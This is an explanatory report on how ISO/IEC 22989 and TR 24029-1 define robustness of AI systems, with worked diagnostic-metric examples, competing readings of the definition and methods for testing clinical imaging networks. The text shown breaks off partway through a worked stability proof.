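# Robustness of AI Systems in ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, and Its Limits in Clinical Use

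## What are the two documents, and which terms are needed to read them?

ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 are publications on artificial intelligence (AI) from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The first, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), is a vocabulary. The second, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is an overview of methods for testing neural networks, the type of AI model used in most current software for reading medical images. Both define robustness, which is roughly an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. This matters to hospitals because they often buy systems that were developed using data from other hospitals' patients.

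### The publishers

ISO is a non-governmental organization based in Geneva whose members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in the United Kingdom, DIN in Germany and ANSI in the United States. According to iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a standards seller's page about the AI committee, ISO dates from 1947, draws on experts from more than 170 member countries and publishes voluntary standards. The IEC does similar work for electrical and electronic technology.

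ISO and IEC both cover computing, so they run a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, which has a subcommittee for AI, SC 42. According to ISO, SC 42 was created in 2017. JTC 1 made the decision at a plenary meeting in Vladivostok, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024). ANSI provides SC 42's secretariat.

SC 42, whose remit is AI in general, prepared both documents. It exchanges documents with ISO's committees on health informatics and on quality management for medical devices, and with the IEC's committee on medical equipment. But it wrote the vocabulary for every type of organization, and the test overview for neural networks in any industry.

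### An International Standard and a Technical Report

ISO/IEC 22989 is an International Standard, which ISO (2024) describes as the result of an agreement between its member bodies. A technical committee works on a draft until it reaches consensus. At least 75% of the member bodies that vote must then approve the text before a final confirming vote. TR 24029-1 is a Technical Report, a category that ISO and IEC keep for background material, such as surveys of the state of the art.

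The practical difference lies in a few words that ISO and IEC define in their drafting rules, the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2. "Shall" marks a requirement, which a user must meet to claim conformity with the document. "Should" marks a recommendation. The normative parts of a document are its scope, its definitions, and any requirements and recommendations. The informative parts help the reader, and nobody has to follow them to conform.

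A Technical Report is entirely informative, so SC 42 wrote TR 24029-1 as a description. In it, statistical approaches "usually rely on" a mathematical testing process, and the workflow for assessing robustness is "a typical workflow". Both annexes are labelled "informative", and the clause for normative references, meaning other documents that a user would also have to apply, is empty. Because the report sets no requirements, a product cannot comply with it, even if a vendor advertises that it does.

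ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary, ranks above ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, but an AI system cannot pass or fail either document. The vocabulary's stated scope is to establish terminology and describe concepts, so one can check only whether a writer uses its terms correctly.

The exact wording of a definition in ISO/IEC 22989 matters mostly because other people reuse it. Committees routinely copy definitions from one another. In TR 24029-1, for example, SC 42 took its definition of a neural network from a 2015 general computing vocabulary, and its definitions of "validation" and "verification" from a standard on software quality. ISO and IEC list the development of other standards among the uses of 22989 in its scope. A hospital can also write "robustness as defined in ISO/IEC 22989" into a purchase contract, and if the system later fails, lawyers will argue over the definition's wording. The European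 standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have already issued the vocabulary, unchanged, as a European standard (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2023).

Regulators may also adopt the wording. A notice on the cover of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), a draft amendment to the vocabulary, reminds the voting bodies that national regulations may refer to the finished text. A definition has legal force only if a legislator, a regulator or the parties to a contract give it that force. BSI (2022), in its edition of 22989 for the United Kingdom, also warns that compliance with a standard does not confer immunity from legal obligations.

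Anyone who reuses a definition also needs to name the document and the year. In the 2021 report, SC 42 defined artificial intelligence as a capability of an engineered system to acquire, process and apply knowledge and skills. In the 2022 vocabulary, it defined AI as a discipline, the research and development of AI systems. A contract that mentions only "AI as defined by ISO" would not make clear which definition applies.

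### Current status and access

As of 22 June 2026, ISO's list of SC 42's work showed both documents at stage code 60.60, which means published and in force. No new edition of either was under way, but there were three projects that add to the vocabulary.

Amendment 1 is the most advanced of them. Member bodies voted on the draft between 25 August and 17 November 2025. The amendment deals with generative AI (systems that produce new text, images or other content) and adds entries such as "large language model", "foundation model" and "prompt". It would not change the definitions on trustworthiness in clause 3.5 or the discussion of robustness in 5.15, because the draft lists its changes in page order and goes from clause 3.4 to 3.6 and from 5.12 to 5.18. The European version is planned for publication on 17 March 2027.

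Less is known about the other two projects. ISO/IEC registered a second amendment in October 2025, but its title does not indicate the subject. The third project is a new Part 2 of the vocabulary, titled "Healthcare". In June 2026 both were at stage 20.00, which ISO defines as a newly registered project that has not yet reached the study of a working draft. A medical part could in principle give robustness a narrower meaning for clinical systems, but there was no text to judge yet.

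TR 24029-1 is the first part of a series. Part 2, on formal methods (mathematical proofs about a network's behaviour), has been published. Part 3, on statistical methods, had completed its draft vote by June 2026.

The 60-page ISO/IEC 22989 is free. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 costs 159 Swiss francs for 31 pages. Free previews include its definitions, but most of the detail on how to test for robustness is only in the paid text.

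### Terms from machine learning

A neural network is a network of simple processing elements joined by links with adjustable weights. Each element takes in numbers, applies a non-linear function to them (a threshold, for example) and either passes the result to other elements or presents it as output. A network for chest X-rays, for instance, might take in the brightness of every pixel and output a score for pneumonia between 0 and 1. The weights are arbitrary at first, so the score is worthless. During training, an algorithm runs the network on thousands of images for which the correct answer is recorded, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes a rule for recognizing pneumonia at any stage, which is a large part of why such systems need special tests. TR 24029-1 notes in its introduction that neural networks are hard to explain and that their non-linear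 nature sometimes leads to unexpected behaviour.

The images that the algorithm learns from are the training data, and the answer attached to each image is its label. Developers treat these labels as the "ground truth", but ISO/IEC 22989 notes that a label does not always match the real-world value. If the label on an X-ray records a radiologist's mistake, a network that agrees with the label is wrong about the patient but is still marked correct in the test.

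Developers assess the final model on test data. The vocabulary defines these data as disjoint from the training data, which matters because a large network can memorize the examples it was trained on. Developers also set aside validation data to choose between candidate models. Readers from medicine may confuse this with external validation, which means testing a model on patients from a site, period or population not used in its development. "Validation" has a third meaning in TR 24029-1, where it is confirmation, by objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for its intended use.

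A distribution describes how often each possible value occurs. The 2025 draft amendment formally defines a probability distribution as a function that relates all possible outcomes of an observation to their probabilities. The ages of a clinic's patients have a distribution, as do the brightness levels of its X-rays and combinations of features such as age, smoking and diagnosis. Two hospitals can treat the same diseases and still have different distributions if one sees severe cases more often.

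If developers randomly divide one hospital's X-rays into training and test data, both sets follow the same distribution. A good result on the test data is evidence that the system will perform well on other patients from that hospital, over the same period and with the same scanners. It is much weaker evidence about performance at a hospital with different patients or scanners.

### Terms from diagnostic testing

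A robust system maintains its performance, so an assessment of robustness depends largely on how performance is measured. ISO/IEC 22989 defines performance as a "measurable result". For an AI system, this means how well it does its task by a stated metric, which is called functional correctness in ISO/IEC 25059, a standard on software quality. Several metrics are commonly used for diagnostic systems, and one can improve while another gets worse.

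In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The system gives each patient a score and flags everyone whose score is above a chosen threshold.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| **Not flagged** | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Accuracy is the share of patients whom the system classifies correctly, here 890 (80 plus 810) in 1,000, or 89%. A system that never flagged anybody would be more accurate, at 90%, because it would be right about the 900 patients without the disease.

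Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the system flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag, here 810 out of 900, or 90%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the probability that a flagged patient has the disease. Of the 170 flagged patients, 80 are sick, so the PPV is about 47%.

Unlike sensitivity and specificity, the PPV depends directly on prevalence:

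$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

Move the same system to a screening programme in which only 2% of people have the disease, and assume that sensitivity and specificity stay as they were. Of 1,000 people 20 are sick, and the system flags 16 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 healthy ones. The PPV drops to 16 out of 114, about 14%, while accuracy goes up slightly, from 89% to 89.8%. Did the system maintain its level of performance? By sensitivity and specificity it did, by accuracy it improved a little, and by PPV it lost more than two thirds. (The assumption is also generous. Screening tends to turn up earlier and milder disease, which is harder to detect, so in practice sensitivity would probably fall as well.)

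All of these figures depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more sick patients but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus specificity, for every possible threshold. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes the plot in one number, which is 1 for perfect separation of sick and healthy patients and 0.5 for guessing. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. The table's patients form 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. If the sick patient has the higher score in 81,000 of them and there are no ties, the AUC is 0.90.

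The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on their size. Calibration is how well the scores, read as probabilities, match what actually happens. In a well-calibrated system, about 20 in 100 patients with a score of 0.2 have the disease. If a software fault cut all of that system's scores in half, the order of the patients and the AUC would stay the same, but the scores would add up to about 50 expected cases among the 1,000 patients, when there are 100. A doctor who treats everyone with a score above 0.2 would then miss all the patients whose true risk is between 20% and 40%.

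## What exactly do the definitions say?

TR 24029-1 and ISO/IEC 22989 share a one-sentence definition of robustness that is very strict if taken literally. The explanations around it are much looser, so the same system can count as robust or not, depending on which passage one relies on and how one reads it.

### The wording

In entry 3.6 of TR 24029-1, ISO/IEC (2021) defined robustness in these words: "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". According to a note below the entry, the report "mainly describes data input circumstances such as domain change", but the definition is broader to avoid excluding hardware failure and other circumstances. A domain change might be a move from adult patients to children, and a hardware failure might be a faulty memory chip that corrupts some of the network's weights.

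In clause 4.1.1 of the same report, SC 42 also describes robustness properties as being about the "degree to which the system performs with atypical data", meaning data unlike those people expect in normal operation. This is weaker than the definition in entry 3.6, which requires performance to stay where it was. The description in clause 4.1.1 covers only how well the system performs on unusual data, even if it performs poorly.

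The entry for robustness was fairly new in 2021. A year earlier, SC 42 had published TR 24028, an overview of trustworthiness in AI, which does not include robustness among its defined terms (ISO/IEC, 2020). That report discusses robustness only in a later clause that also covers reliability and resilience.

ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard, defines robustness in clause 3.5, on trustworthiness, and discusses it in clause 5.15.2, "AI robustness". The definition is essentially the same as the one in TR 24029-1. ISO/IEC (2025) adopted the vocabulary's terms in a draft of Part 3 of the robustness series, on statistical methods, and repeated the sentence about maintaining performance under any circumstances. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, found the same idea in the 2021 draft of the vocabulary and in three other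 ISO/IEC documents, and call it widely accepted. Their version gives external interference and harsh environmental conditions as examples of such circumstances.

The definition of robustness does not include the words "comparable" or "dissimilar", although people often summarize the two documents as saying that a robust system performs comparably on dissimilar inputs. SC 42 used "dissimilar" in clause 5.2.1 of TR 24029-1, in an example of a badly written goal. "Comparable" is not in entry 3.6 or clause 4.1.1 of that report, and appears to come from clause 5.15.2 of ISO/IEC 22989. Anyone who wants to hold a vendor to comparable performance should therefore quote that clause as well as the definition.

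Quotations should also come from the current text. A corrected version of the 2022 vocabulary is dated December 2025, according to the cover of the Slovenian edition, SIST (2026).

### What each phrase means

The definition applies to an "AI system", which can include more than a neural network. In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC allowed for robustness through organizational as well as technical measures, for example when a system detects an unusual input and hands control to a human operator. Suppose a hospital's software sends every blurred X-ray to a radiologist. The network may read blurred X-rays badly, but the hospital's diagnoses could be as good as before. A vendor who tests the network alone and a hospital that tests the network and radiologist together could then reach opposite conclusions about robustness, and both would be using the definition correctly.

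"Level of performance" is just as open to interpretation. ISO/IEC (2022) defines performance as a "measurable result" and adds in a note that the findings can be quantitative or qualitative. Neither the definition nor the note specifies whether an evaluator should use accuracy, sensitivity or PPV. The choice matters because, as the screening example in the previous section showed, a system can maintain its sensitivity while its PPV drops by more than two thirds. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), who studied the robustness requirement in the EU's AI Act, argue for this reason that robustness depends, among other things, on which aspects of performance one has in mind, and so is not a fixed property of a system.

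The word "its" is also ambiguous, because the system's level could be the level it reaches in normal use or the level somebody requires of it. Ordinary English favours the first meaning, since a runner who maintains her pace keeps the pace she was already running. But Wang and colleagues report that SC 42, in TR 24028 and the draft vocabulary, connected robustness with a system operating properly, as its developers intended, which suggests a required level.

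The draft of Part 3 has a separate term, "stability", for maintaining output rather than performance. ISO/IEC defined it as the ability to produce invariant output when specified perturbations change the input. If a little random noise on an X-ray changes the network's answer from "pneumonia" to "healthy", that is a failure of stability, and probably also of performance. But stability isn't always good. If a patient develops pneumonia between two X-rays, the output should change. And a system that never flags anybody is perfectly stable, because no perturbation can alter its answer. The draft lets the evaluator decide whether to expect an unchanged output or one that changes within a given limit.

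"Any circumstances" has no stated boundary. SC 42 has used narrower wording elsewhere for what a test can show. The introduction to Part 2 of the series, on formal methods, refers to maintaining performance under "varying conditions" (ISO/IEC, 2023), and a similar sentence in the draft of Part 3 uses "locally varying conditions". The account of classification in TR 24028 was narrower still. According to Wang and colleagues' description of it, a robust classifier consistently classifies known inputs and inputs within a certain range of them, so it only has to handle new cases that are not significantly different from familiar ones. An X-ray from a slightly newer model of the same scanner would probably be within that range, but an X-ray of a newborn probably would not be if the network was trained on adults.

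"Comparable" sounds more lenient than "maintain", because two results can be comparable without being equal. But it also rules out large improvements. A system that scores 80% on typical data and 92% on atypical data has maintained its performance, but the two scores are hardly comparable. A careful evaluator would suspect that the supposedly difficult test set was easier.

In TR 24029-1, data are "atypical" if they differ from what people expect in operation (clause 4.1.1), whereas inputs are "dissimilar" if they differ from the training data (clause 5.2.1). Wang and colleagues merge the two meanings when they report that, in TR 24029-1 and the draft vocabulary, typical data are known inputs from training. That does not match the wording of clause 4.1.1.

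The difference can affect test results. Suppose developers train a network on X-rays of adults and sell it to a children's hospital. A child's X-ray is dissimilar to the training data but typical at that hospital. If the evaluator measures the reference level on ordinary child patients there and then tests the network on unusual ones, the two results might be equally bad. The test would find no drop, although the network performs far worse than it did on adults. Conversely, developers sometimes add extra examples of a rare disease to the training data so that the network has enough to learn from. A patient with that disease is then atypical in the clinic but similar to the training data.

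TR 24029-1 also warns against using "dissimilar" without further detail. Under clause 5.2.1, robustness goals need to be well defined, and being "robust to inputs dissimilar to those on which it has been trained" is not defined well enough, because a network can comply with this goal fully or not at all, depending on the input. For the chest X-ray network, dissimilar inputs might include an adult's X-ray at slightly lower brightness, a child's X-ray and a photograph of a cat. The network might handle the darker X-ray perfectly and get the child's wrong, while the cat photograph has no correct pneumonia score. A vendor could therefore meet the goal by choosing easy dissimilar inputs.

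If the vocabulary does describe robustness in terms of comparable performance on dissimilar inputs, SC 42 used much the same phrase in 2022 that it had criticized in 2021. The criticism was about test goals, and a vocabulary only describes concepts, so the two documents don't quite contradict each other. But the criticism applies in full if a buyer copies the phrase into a contract, because the phrase then becomes a goal.

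### Three readings of the definition

To compare possible meanings, let $P(c)$ be the system's performance under conditions $c$, measured by a single metric where higher is better. Let $c_0$ be the expected conditions, so $P(c_0)$ is the reference level.

On the *no-drop reading*, performance never falls below the reference level:

$$P(c) \geq P(c_0) \quad \text{for every circumstance } c$$

On the *tolerance reading*, performance may fall, but the drop must not exceed a tolerance $t$ that somebody fixes before the test:

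$$P(c_0) - P(c) \leq t \quad \text{for every tested condition } c$$

On the *floor reading*, the size of the drop is irrelevant, and performance must stay at or above a performance floor $f$:

$$P(c) \geq f \quad \text{for every tested condition } c$$

A model can count as robust under one of these readings but not another. In an invented example, the tolerance is 5 percentage points and the floor is 85%. Model A classifies 95% of typical cases and 88% of atypical cases correctly, while model B classifies 80% and 79% correctly.

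| | Typical data | Atypical data | Performance drop | No-drop reading | Tolerance reading (5 points) | Floor reading (85%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 95% | 88% | 7 points | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| **Model B** | 80% | 79% | 1 point | Fails | Passes | Fails |

Only B is robust under the tolerance, and only A is robust under the floor. Yet A is the better model for both groups of patients, and would correctly classify nine more out of 100 atypical patients than B would.

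The disagreement comes from the reference level. Rewriting the tolerance condition as $P(c) \geq P(c_0) - t$ shows that a tolerance is also a floor, but one that depends on the system's own performance at $c_0$. The floor is 90% for A and 75% for B. The better a model does on typical data, the better it must do on atypical data to meet the tolerance condition.

The tolerance reading can penalize improvements. Suppose B's developers retrain it and it now scores 90% on typical data and 84% on atypical data. Both scores have improved, but the drop has grown from 1 point to 6, so B no longer counts as robust. The tolerance reading also counts some useless systems as robust. A network that gives every patient the same score has an AUC of 0.5 in every hospital, so its performance never drops.

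The floor reading avoids both problems but has weaknesses of its own. Model B fails the floor even on typical data, where nothing has changed, so the hospital learns that B is a weak model but not how change affects its performance. A model that scored 99% on typical data and 85% on atypical data would pass, but a hospital would want to know about the 14-point drop because whatever caused it might get worse.

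The phrase "maintain its level" supports the tolerance reading, if one allows some slack, and so does "comparable". The remark about operation as the developers intended fits the floor reading better. Clause 4.1.1 of TR 24029-1 doesn't settle which reading is right, because an evaluator could satisfy it by reporting the 88% and the 79% without judging whether the system is robust.

Researchers and SC 42 have mostly measured robustness by the drop in performance. According to Wang and colleagues, a well-known review of machine-learning testing by Zhang and colleagues treats robustness as the difference between a system's correctness with and without perturbations. In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC requires the performance-drop method to count a system as robust if the drop is below a threshold set before the assessment. With a threshold of 5 points, B would pass and A would fail, so a hospital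 that looked only at the result would buy B, which makes more mistakes on both kinds of patient.

### Why no useful system can meet the definition literally

The no-drop reading is the closest to the literal words. Models A and B both fail it, as would almost any model worth using.

One reason is that some circumstances destroy the information that a system needs. If an X-ray machine breaks down and produces only black images, the network receives the same input for every patient and gives every patient the same score, so the AUC is 0.5. A network that did better than 0.5 in normal use has then failed to maintain its performance, and no engineering could have prevented this. It is hard to exclude a broken machine from the definition, because the note to entry 3.6 shows that the definition is meant to allow for hardware failure.

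But a system's performance can drop even when nothing breaks. In the previous section's example, the system misclassified 110 of 1,000 patients (20 with the disease and 90 without). If a clinic received only patients like those 110, the system's accuracy there would be 0%. Every system that makes mistakes has some group of patients like this. ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 supports counting a different mix of patients as a changed circumstance. It gave the example of a speech recognition system whose users shift from half male to 80% male, and treated the resulting change in performance as a robustness concern.

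Chance variation adds a further difficulty. Suppose a system's true accuracy is 89% and an evaluator tests it repeatedly on fresh samples of 1,000 patients from the same hospital. The results will typically differ from 89% by about one point. If the evaluator tolerates no drop below 89%, the system will fail about half of these tests even though nothing has changed.

A network that stayed perfect everywhere would satisfy the no-drop reading, but so would a useless one that gave every patient the same score.

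Defenders of the definition can reply that it only names a property and that the test sets the limits. Similarly, a dictionary might define "waterproof" as "not letting water in" without mentioning depth, but people understand that a waterproof watch has a depth limit. The manufacturer prints "50 metres" on the case and tests the watch to that depth.

TR 24029-1 supports this reply. Clause 4.1.1 lists "To what degree is the system required to be robust?" among the questions that robustness goals should answer, which would make no sense if robustness were all or nothing. Clause 5.1 deals with whether a model is "sufficiently robust" for the chosen goals. SC 42 also acknowledged that tests are unlikely to cover enough of the possible inputs to guarantee anything about a system's performance, so it can hardly have expected anyone to demonstrate robustness under literally any circumstances.

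The reply works for someone who has the whole report and follows its procedure for setting goals, but less well for someone who has only the definition. Calling a system "robust as defined in ISO/IEC 22989" is misleading in the same way as advertising a watch as "waterproof" without giving a depth. If the system fails, the hospital can point to "any circumstances", and the vendor can answer that nobody could have meant that. Both arguments would be reasonable, because the definition contains no metric, list of conditions or limit.

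### ISO/IEC 25059, reliability and resilience

ISO/IEC 25059, part of the SQuaRE family of software quality standards, is a quality model for AI systems. It divides quality into characteristics and sub-characteristics that people can specify and measure. Its definition of robustness follows the one in ISO/IEC 22989 with two changes. According to arc42, a website on software architecture, ISO/IEC 25059 defines robustness as a "degree" rather than an ability, and what the system must maintain is its "level of functional correctness".

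The change from "performance" to "functional correctness" avoids a misunderstanding between two professions. According to arc42, software engineers usually use "performance" to mean speed and efficiency, while AI researchers use it to mean how well a system does its task. Suppose a program for detecting strokes on brain scans normally takes two minutes, but takes forty when the hospital's network is busy. If its answers are as accurate as ever, it is still robust under ISO/IEC 25059. But the delay would matter to doctors treating a stroke, and one could argue that the program is not robust under the vocabulary's broad definition of performance as a measurable result.

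The other change is from "ability" to "degree". Wang and colleagues, who worked from a 2022 draft of ISO/IEC 25059, see it as a refinement that emphasizes measurement. It brings the definition closer to clause 4.1.1 of TR 24029-1, which already used "degree". But the definition still includes "any circumstances" and provides no scale for measuring the degree. One system might lose 2 points in each of ten tested conditions, while another loses 20 points in one condition and nothing in the other nine. Both lose 2 points on average, but the second system's worst loss is ten times as large, and the definition does not determine which system is more robust.

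The draft was more concrete about circumstances. The examples Wang and colleagues list include unseen, biased and invalid inputs, adversarial inputs (altered on purpose to cause an error), external interference and harsh environmental conditions.

ISO/IEC documents are also inconsistent about how robustness relates to reliability. TR 24028 defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", a definition taken from an information security standard. ISO/IEC 25059 makes robustness a sub-characteristic of reliability, as Part 2 of the robustness series confirms. Wang and colleagues add that the draft of ISO/IEC 25059 lists it there alongside maturity, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability. But they also report that in TR 24028 and the 2021 draft of the vocabulary, robustness encompasses reliability and resilience. The published vocabulary defines robustness,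 reliability and resilience in separate clauses (5.15.2 to 5.15.4), and its introduction lists them together as properties for comparing AI systems.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "reliability", which Wang and colleagues describe as relating to specified functions, conditions and operating times. "Any circumstances" covers more than specified conditions, so on the floor reading every robust system is also reliable, provided the floor is high enough to count as intended behaviour. On the tolerance reading, a consistently bad system is robust but not reliable. Wang and colleagues find it reasonable to place robustness under reliability, because the functions of an AI system are hard to specify completely. They also conclude that researchers do not yet fully understand how robustness, resilience and reliability are related.

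The choice of definition changes what a requirement for reliability covers. A contract that asks for "reliability according to ISO/IEC 25059" also requires robustness, because that standard treats robustness as part of reliability. If the contract uses the TR 24028 definition instead, it requires consistent intended behaviour, and the parties could argue about whether that extends to unusual patients.

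Resilience has more to do with trouble that has already arrived. In a draft standard on the resilience of systems, ISO/IEC (2024) defined it as the ability to provide the required capability "when faced with adversity", and added in a note that the requirement can be different under adversity. This corresponds to a floor that depends on the condition:

$$P(c) \geq f(c) \quad \text{for every tested condition } c$$

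A hospital might, for example, require 90% sensitivity in normal operation and accept 80% during a power failure, when the software runs on a weaker backup computer. If sensitivity fell from 92% to 82% during a power failure, the system would meet both requirements and count as resilient, but it would not count as robust if the largest drop allowed were 5 percentage points.

### Definitions from software engineering and laboratories

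Long before SC 42 existed, software engineers defined robustness as the degree to which a system or component can function correctly despite "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". Shahrokni and Feldt (2013) quote this definition in their systematic review of research on software robustness. It goes back at least to a 1990 glossary by the IEEE, an engineering association, and the standards bodies republished it as recently as 2017.

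This definition covers fewer circumstances than SC 42's, since it names only two kinds. It is also closer to the floor reading, because "function correctly" is an absolute standard. A program that is wrong half the time both before and during the stress has maintained its level of performance, but it has not functioned correctly.

The definitions also differ on invalid inputs. If a form asks for a patient's age and somebody types "abc", the program functions correctly by displaying an error message. Diagnostic networks need something similar, because a pneumonia network will produce a score between 0 and 1 even for an X-ray of a knee. The older definition covers this case easily, since the correct behaviour is to reject the image. SC 42's definition is harder to apply, because an evaluator cannot calculate sensitivity for pneumonia on knee X-rays, so there is no level of performance to maintain.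 The evaluator would have to add another metric, such as the share of invalid images that the system rejects.

SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, an entry in a reference work on systems engineering, which covers machines and organizations as well as software, lists the software definition and two others from 2016. Scott Jackson's is about withstanding external demands "without degradation or loss of functionality", which is as strict as the no-drop reading. John Brtis's is about the ability to resist degradation under adverse conditions, which leaves room for a tolerance because something can resist degradation and still degrade a little.

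Laboratories that measure substances such as blood glucose have a related term, ruggedness. A measurement method is rugged if it still performs acceptably when people make minor changes in how they carry it out. A technician might heat the sample to 38°C instead of 37°C, or use a chemical from a different batch. If the error in the result stays within the laboratory's limit, the method is rugged with respect to those changes.

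The laboratory definition, ruggedness, is the easiest of these to meet and to check. "Acceptable" requires only a minimum level of performance, and "minor changes" limits the conditions to a list that a laboratory can work through. But ruggedness covers much less than the other definitions. It would suit an X-ray network whose images vary slightly in brightness from day to day. If a hospital has different scanners and sicker patients than the one where the developers trained the network, the changes are not minor, and its doctors could not use evidence of ruggedness to predict how the network would perform there.

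## How is robustness in this sense tested?

The definition lacks a metric, conditions and a limit, so whoever tests a system for robustness has to supply them. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021) describes a typical six-step workflow for testing and groups the methods as statistical, formal or empirical.

### The six-step workflow

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its pneumonia network also works on X-rays from portable machines, which staff wheel to the beds of patients who are too ill to move. It could follow the six steps like this:

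1. State the robustness goals. The hospital decides to test portable X-rays, chooses sensitivity as the metric and sets the tolerance at 5 percentage points. The head of radiology approves these criteria.
2. Plan the tests. The hospital chooses its methods, decides which X-rays to collect and which edge cases to include (patients with pacemakers, for example), and writes a testing protocol.
3. Conduct the tests, in real use, in a simulation or both.
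4. Analyse the outcome with the metric from step 1. Sensitivity turns out to be 88% on X-rays from fixed machines and 81% on portable ones.
5. Interpret the results. The hospital considers whether the 7-point drop comes from the machines or from the sicker patients.
6. Decide whether the system meets the objective. It does not, because 7 is more than 5.

The testing protocol in step 2 covers the rationale, objectives, design, proposed analysis, methodology, monitoring, conduct and record-keeping of the tests. For more detail, ISO/IEC refers readers to the definition of a clinical investigation plan in ISO 14155:2020, entry 3.9. ISO 14155 is the standard for good clinical practice when researchers study medical devices on people, so a hospital's research office will probably know the format already. But the reference is only to a model for the document. A developer who follows it does not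 thereby take on the other duties in ISO 14155. (The Russian edition of the report, *ГОСТ Р 70462.1-2022* (2022), lists the 2011 version of ISO 14155 instead, so a Russian reader would look up an older text.)

If the system misses the objective, the evaluators analyse what went wrong and return to an earlier step. ISO/IEC's examples of next steps are adding goals, changing or adding metrics, considering other aspects and replanning the tests. All of these change the test rather than the network, which can be legitimate, for instance if the hospital discovers that half of its portable X-rays were mislabelled. But the hospital could also go back to step 1, replace sensitivity with accuracy, and pass. Clinical researchers name their main outcome measure in advance to prevent this, but the workflow has no equivalent rule.

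The workflow also leaves out most of the advice a hospital would need on where to get its test data. ISO/IEC listed issues that can affect robustness, such as the amount and diversity of data and the choice between real and synthetic examples, but did not cover them in detail.

### Statistical, formal and empirical methods

Statistical methods measure performance on chosen datasets to determine whether a property reaches a target and how much it changes when conditions change. An evaluator has to choose the test data, the metric, a statistical test for the final decision and the settings of the model. The settings matter because hospitals may run a network on cheaper hardware with rounded weights, and the rounded version could behave differently from the one the developers tested.

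Anyone with the same network and data should be able to reproduce the results. But the results cannot guarantee anything about inputs outside the data, and there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. A small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, has $256^{10{,}000}$ possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Almost all of them are meaningless noise, so an evaluator needs to pick the ones that matter. According to ISO/IEC, there is no general method for judging whether a dataset is relevant, and people often rely on their own judgement.

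Formal methods check whether a property can be proved over the domain of use. Because they rely on mathematical proof, they can cover every input within a region, including inputs nobody has seen. If conditions change, the evaluator must check whether the new conditions still fall within the region that the proof covers. Apart from the size of that region, the main limitation is that someone has to state the property mathematically. This is easy for "the output does not change", but nobody can write a formula for "the patient has pneumonia", so a proof can show that a network's answer stays the same without showing that it is correct.

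Empirical methods use experiments, observation and expert judgement to assess whether a system's behaviour in a particular scenario is satisfactory. One of them is the field trial, which means trying a new system in the situations it is intended for, possibly with a restricted group of users. The bibliography of *ГОСТ Р 70462.1-2022* includes studies of a deep-learning system for diabetic eye disease in clinics, voice-activated home banking, a robot at a train station and software that told Irish wheat farmers when to spray fungicide. A field trial can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in a dataset, such as a nurse learning to ignore the software because it is slow. But other observers might judge the same behaviour differently, and a good result in one clinic may not carry over to another.

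TR 24029-1 also classifies benchmarking, which compares several networks on the same data, as an empirical method. Its bibliography includes a 2018 paper whose title says that rankings from biomedical image competitions should be interpreted "with care".

ISO/IEC acknowledged that each of these methods gives only a partial indication of robustness. Evaluators usually need to use statistical and empirical methods together.

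### Local stability and a worked proof

To apply a formal method, an evaluator writes the network as a mathematical function and the requirement as a mathematical statement, then runs a program that tries to determine whether the statement is true. The result is a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion, according to Part 2 of the series (ISO/IEC, 2023).

The requirement is often stability, meaning that the output does not change. ISO/IEC gives the example of a device that scans patients. Two images of the same patient are never identical, because the patient moves slightly, the light in the room changes or the software adds noise. These differences should not affect the diagnosis.

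A local property concerns one sample input and its surroundings. Let $f(x)$ be the class that the network assigns to an input $x$, such as "pneumonia" or "healthy". The network is locally stable at $x$ if the class does not change for any input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$:

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert \leq \varepsilon$$

(Part 2 also defines "sensitivity", as the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change. This has nothing to do with the share of sick patients whom a system flags. A note to the entry adds that a more sensitive network is *less* likely to change its output when a change is informative, which contradicts the definition and is probably a mistake, since the 2022 draft had it the other way round.)

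A classifier with only two inputs is enough to show how a proof works. Let $x_1$ be the brightness of the lower lungs and $x_2$ the difference between the left and the right lung, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier calculates the score

$$s(x) = 2x_1 + 3x_2 - 2$$

and answers "pneumonia" if the score is above 0 and "healthy" otherwise. An X-ray with $x = (0.5, 0.6)$ has a score of $1 + 1.8 - 2 = 0.8$, so the answer is "pneumonia".

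Now let each input change by up to $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which gives a square around the original point. The score is lowest when both inputs are as small as possible:

$$s(0.4, 0.5) = 0.8 + 1.5 - 2 = 0.3$$

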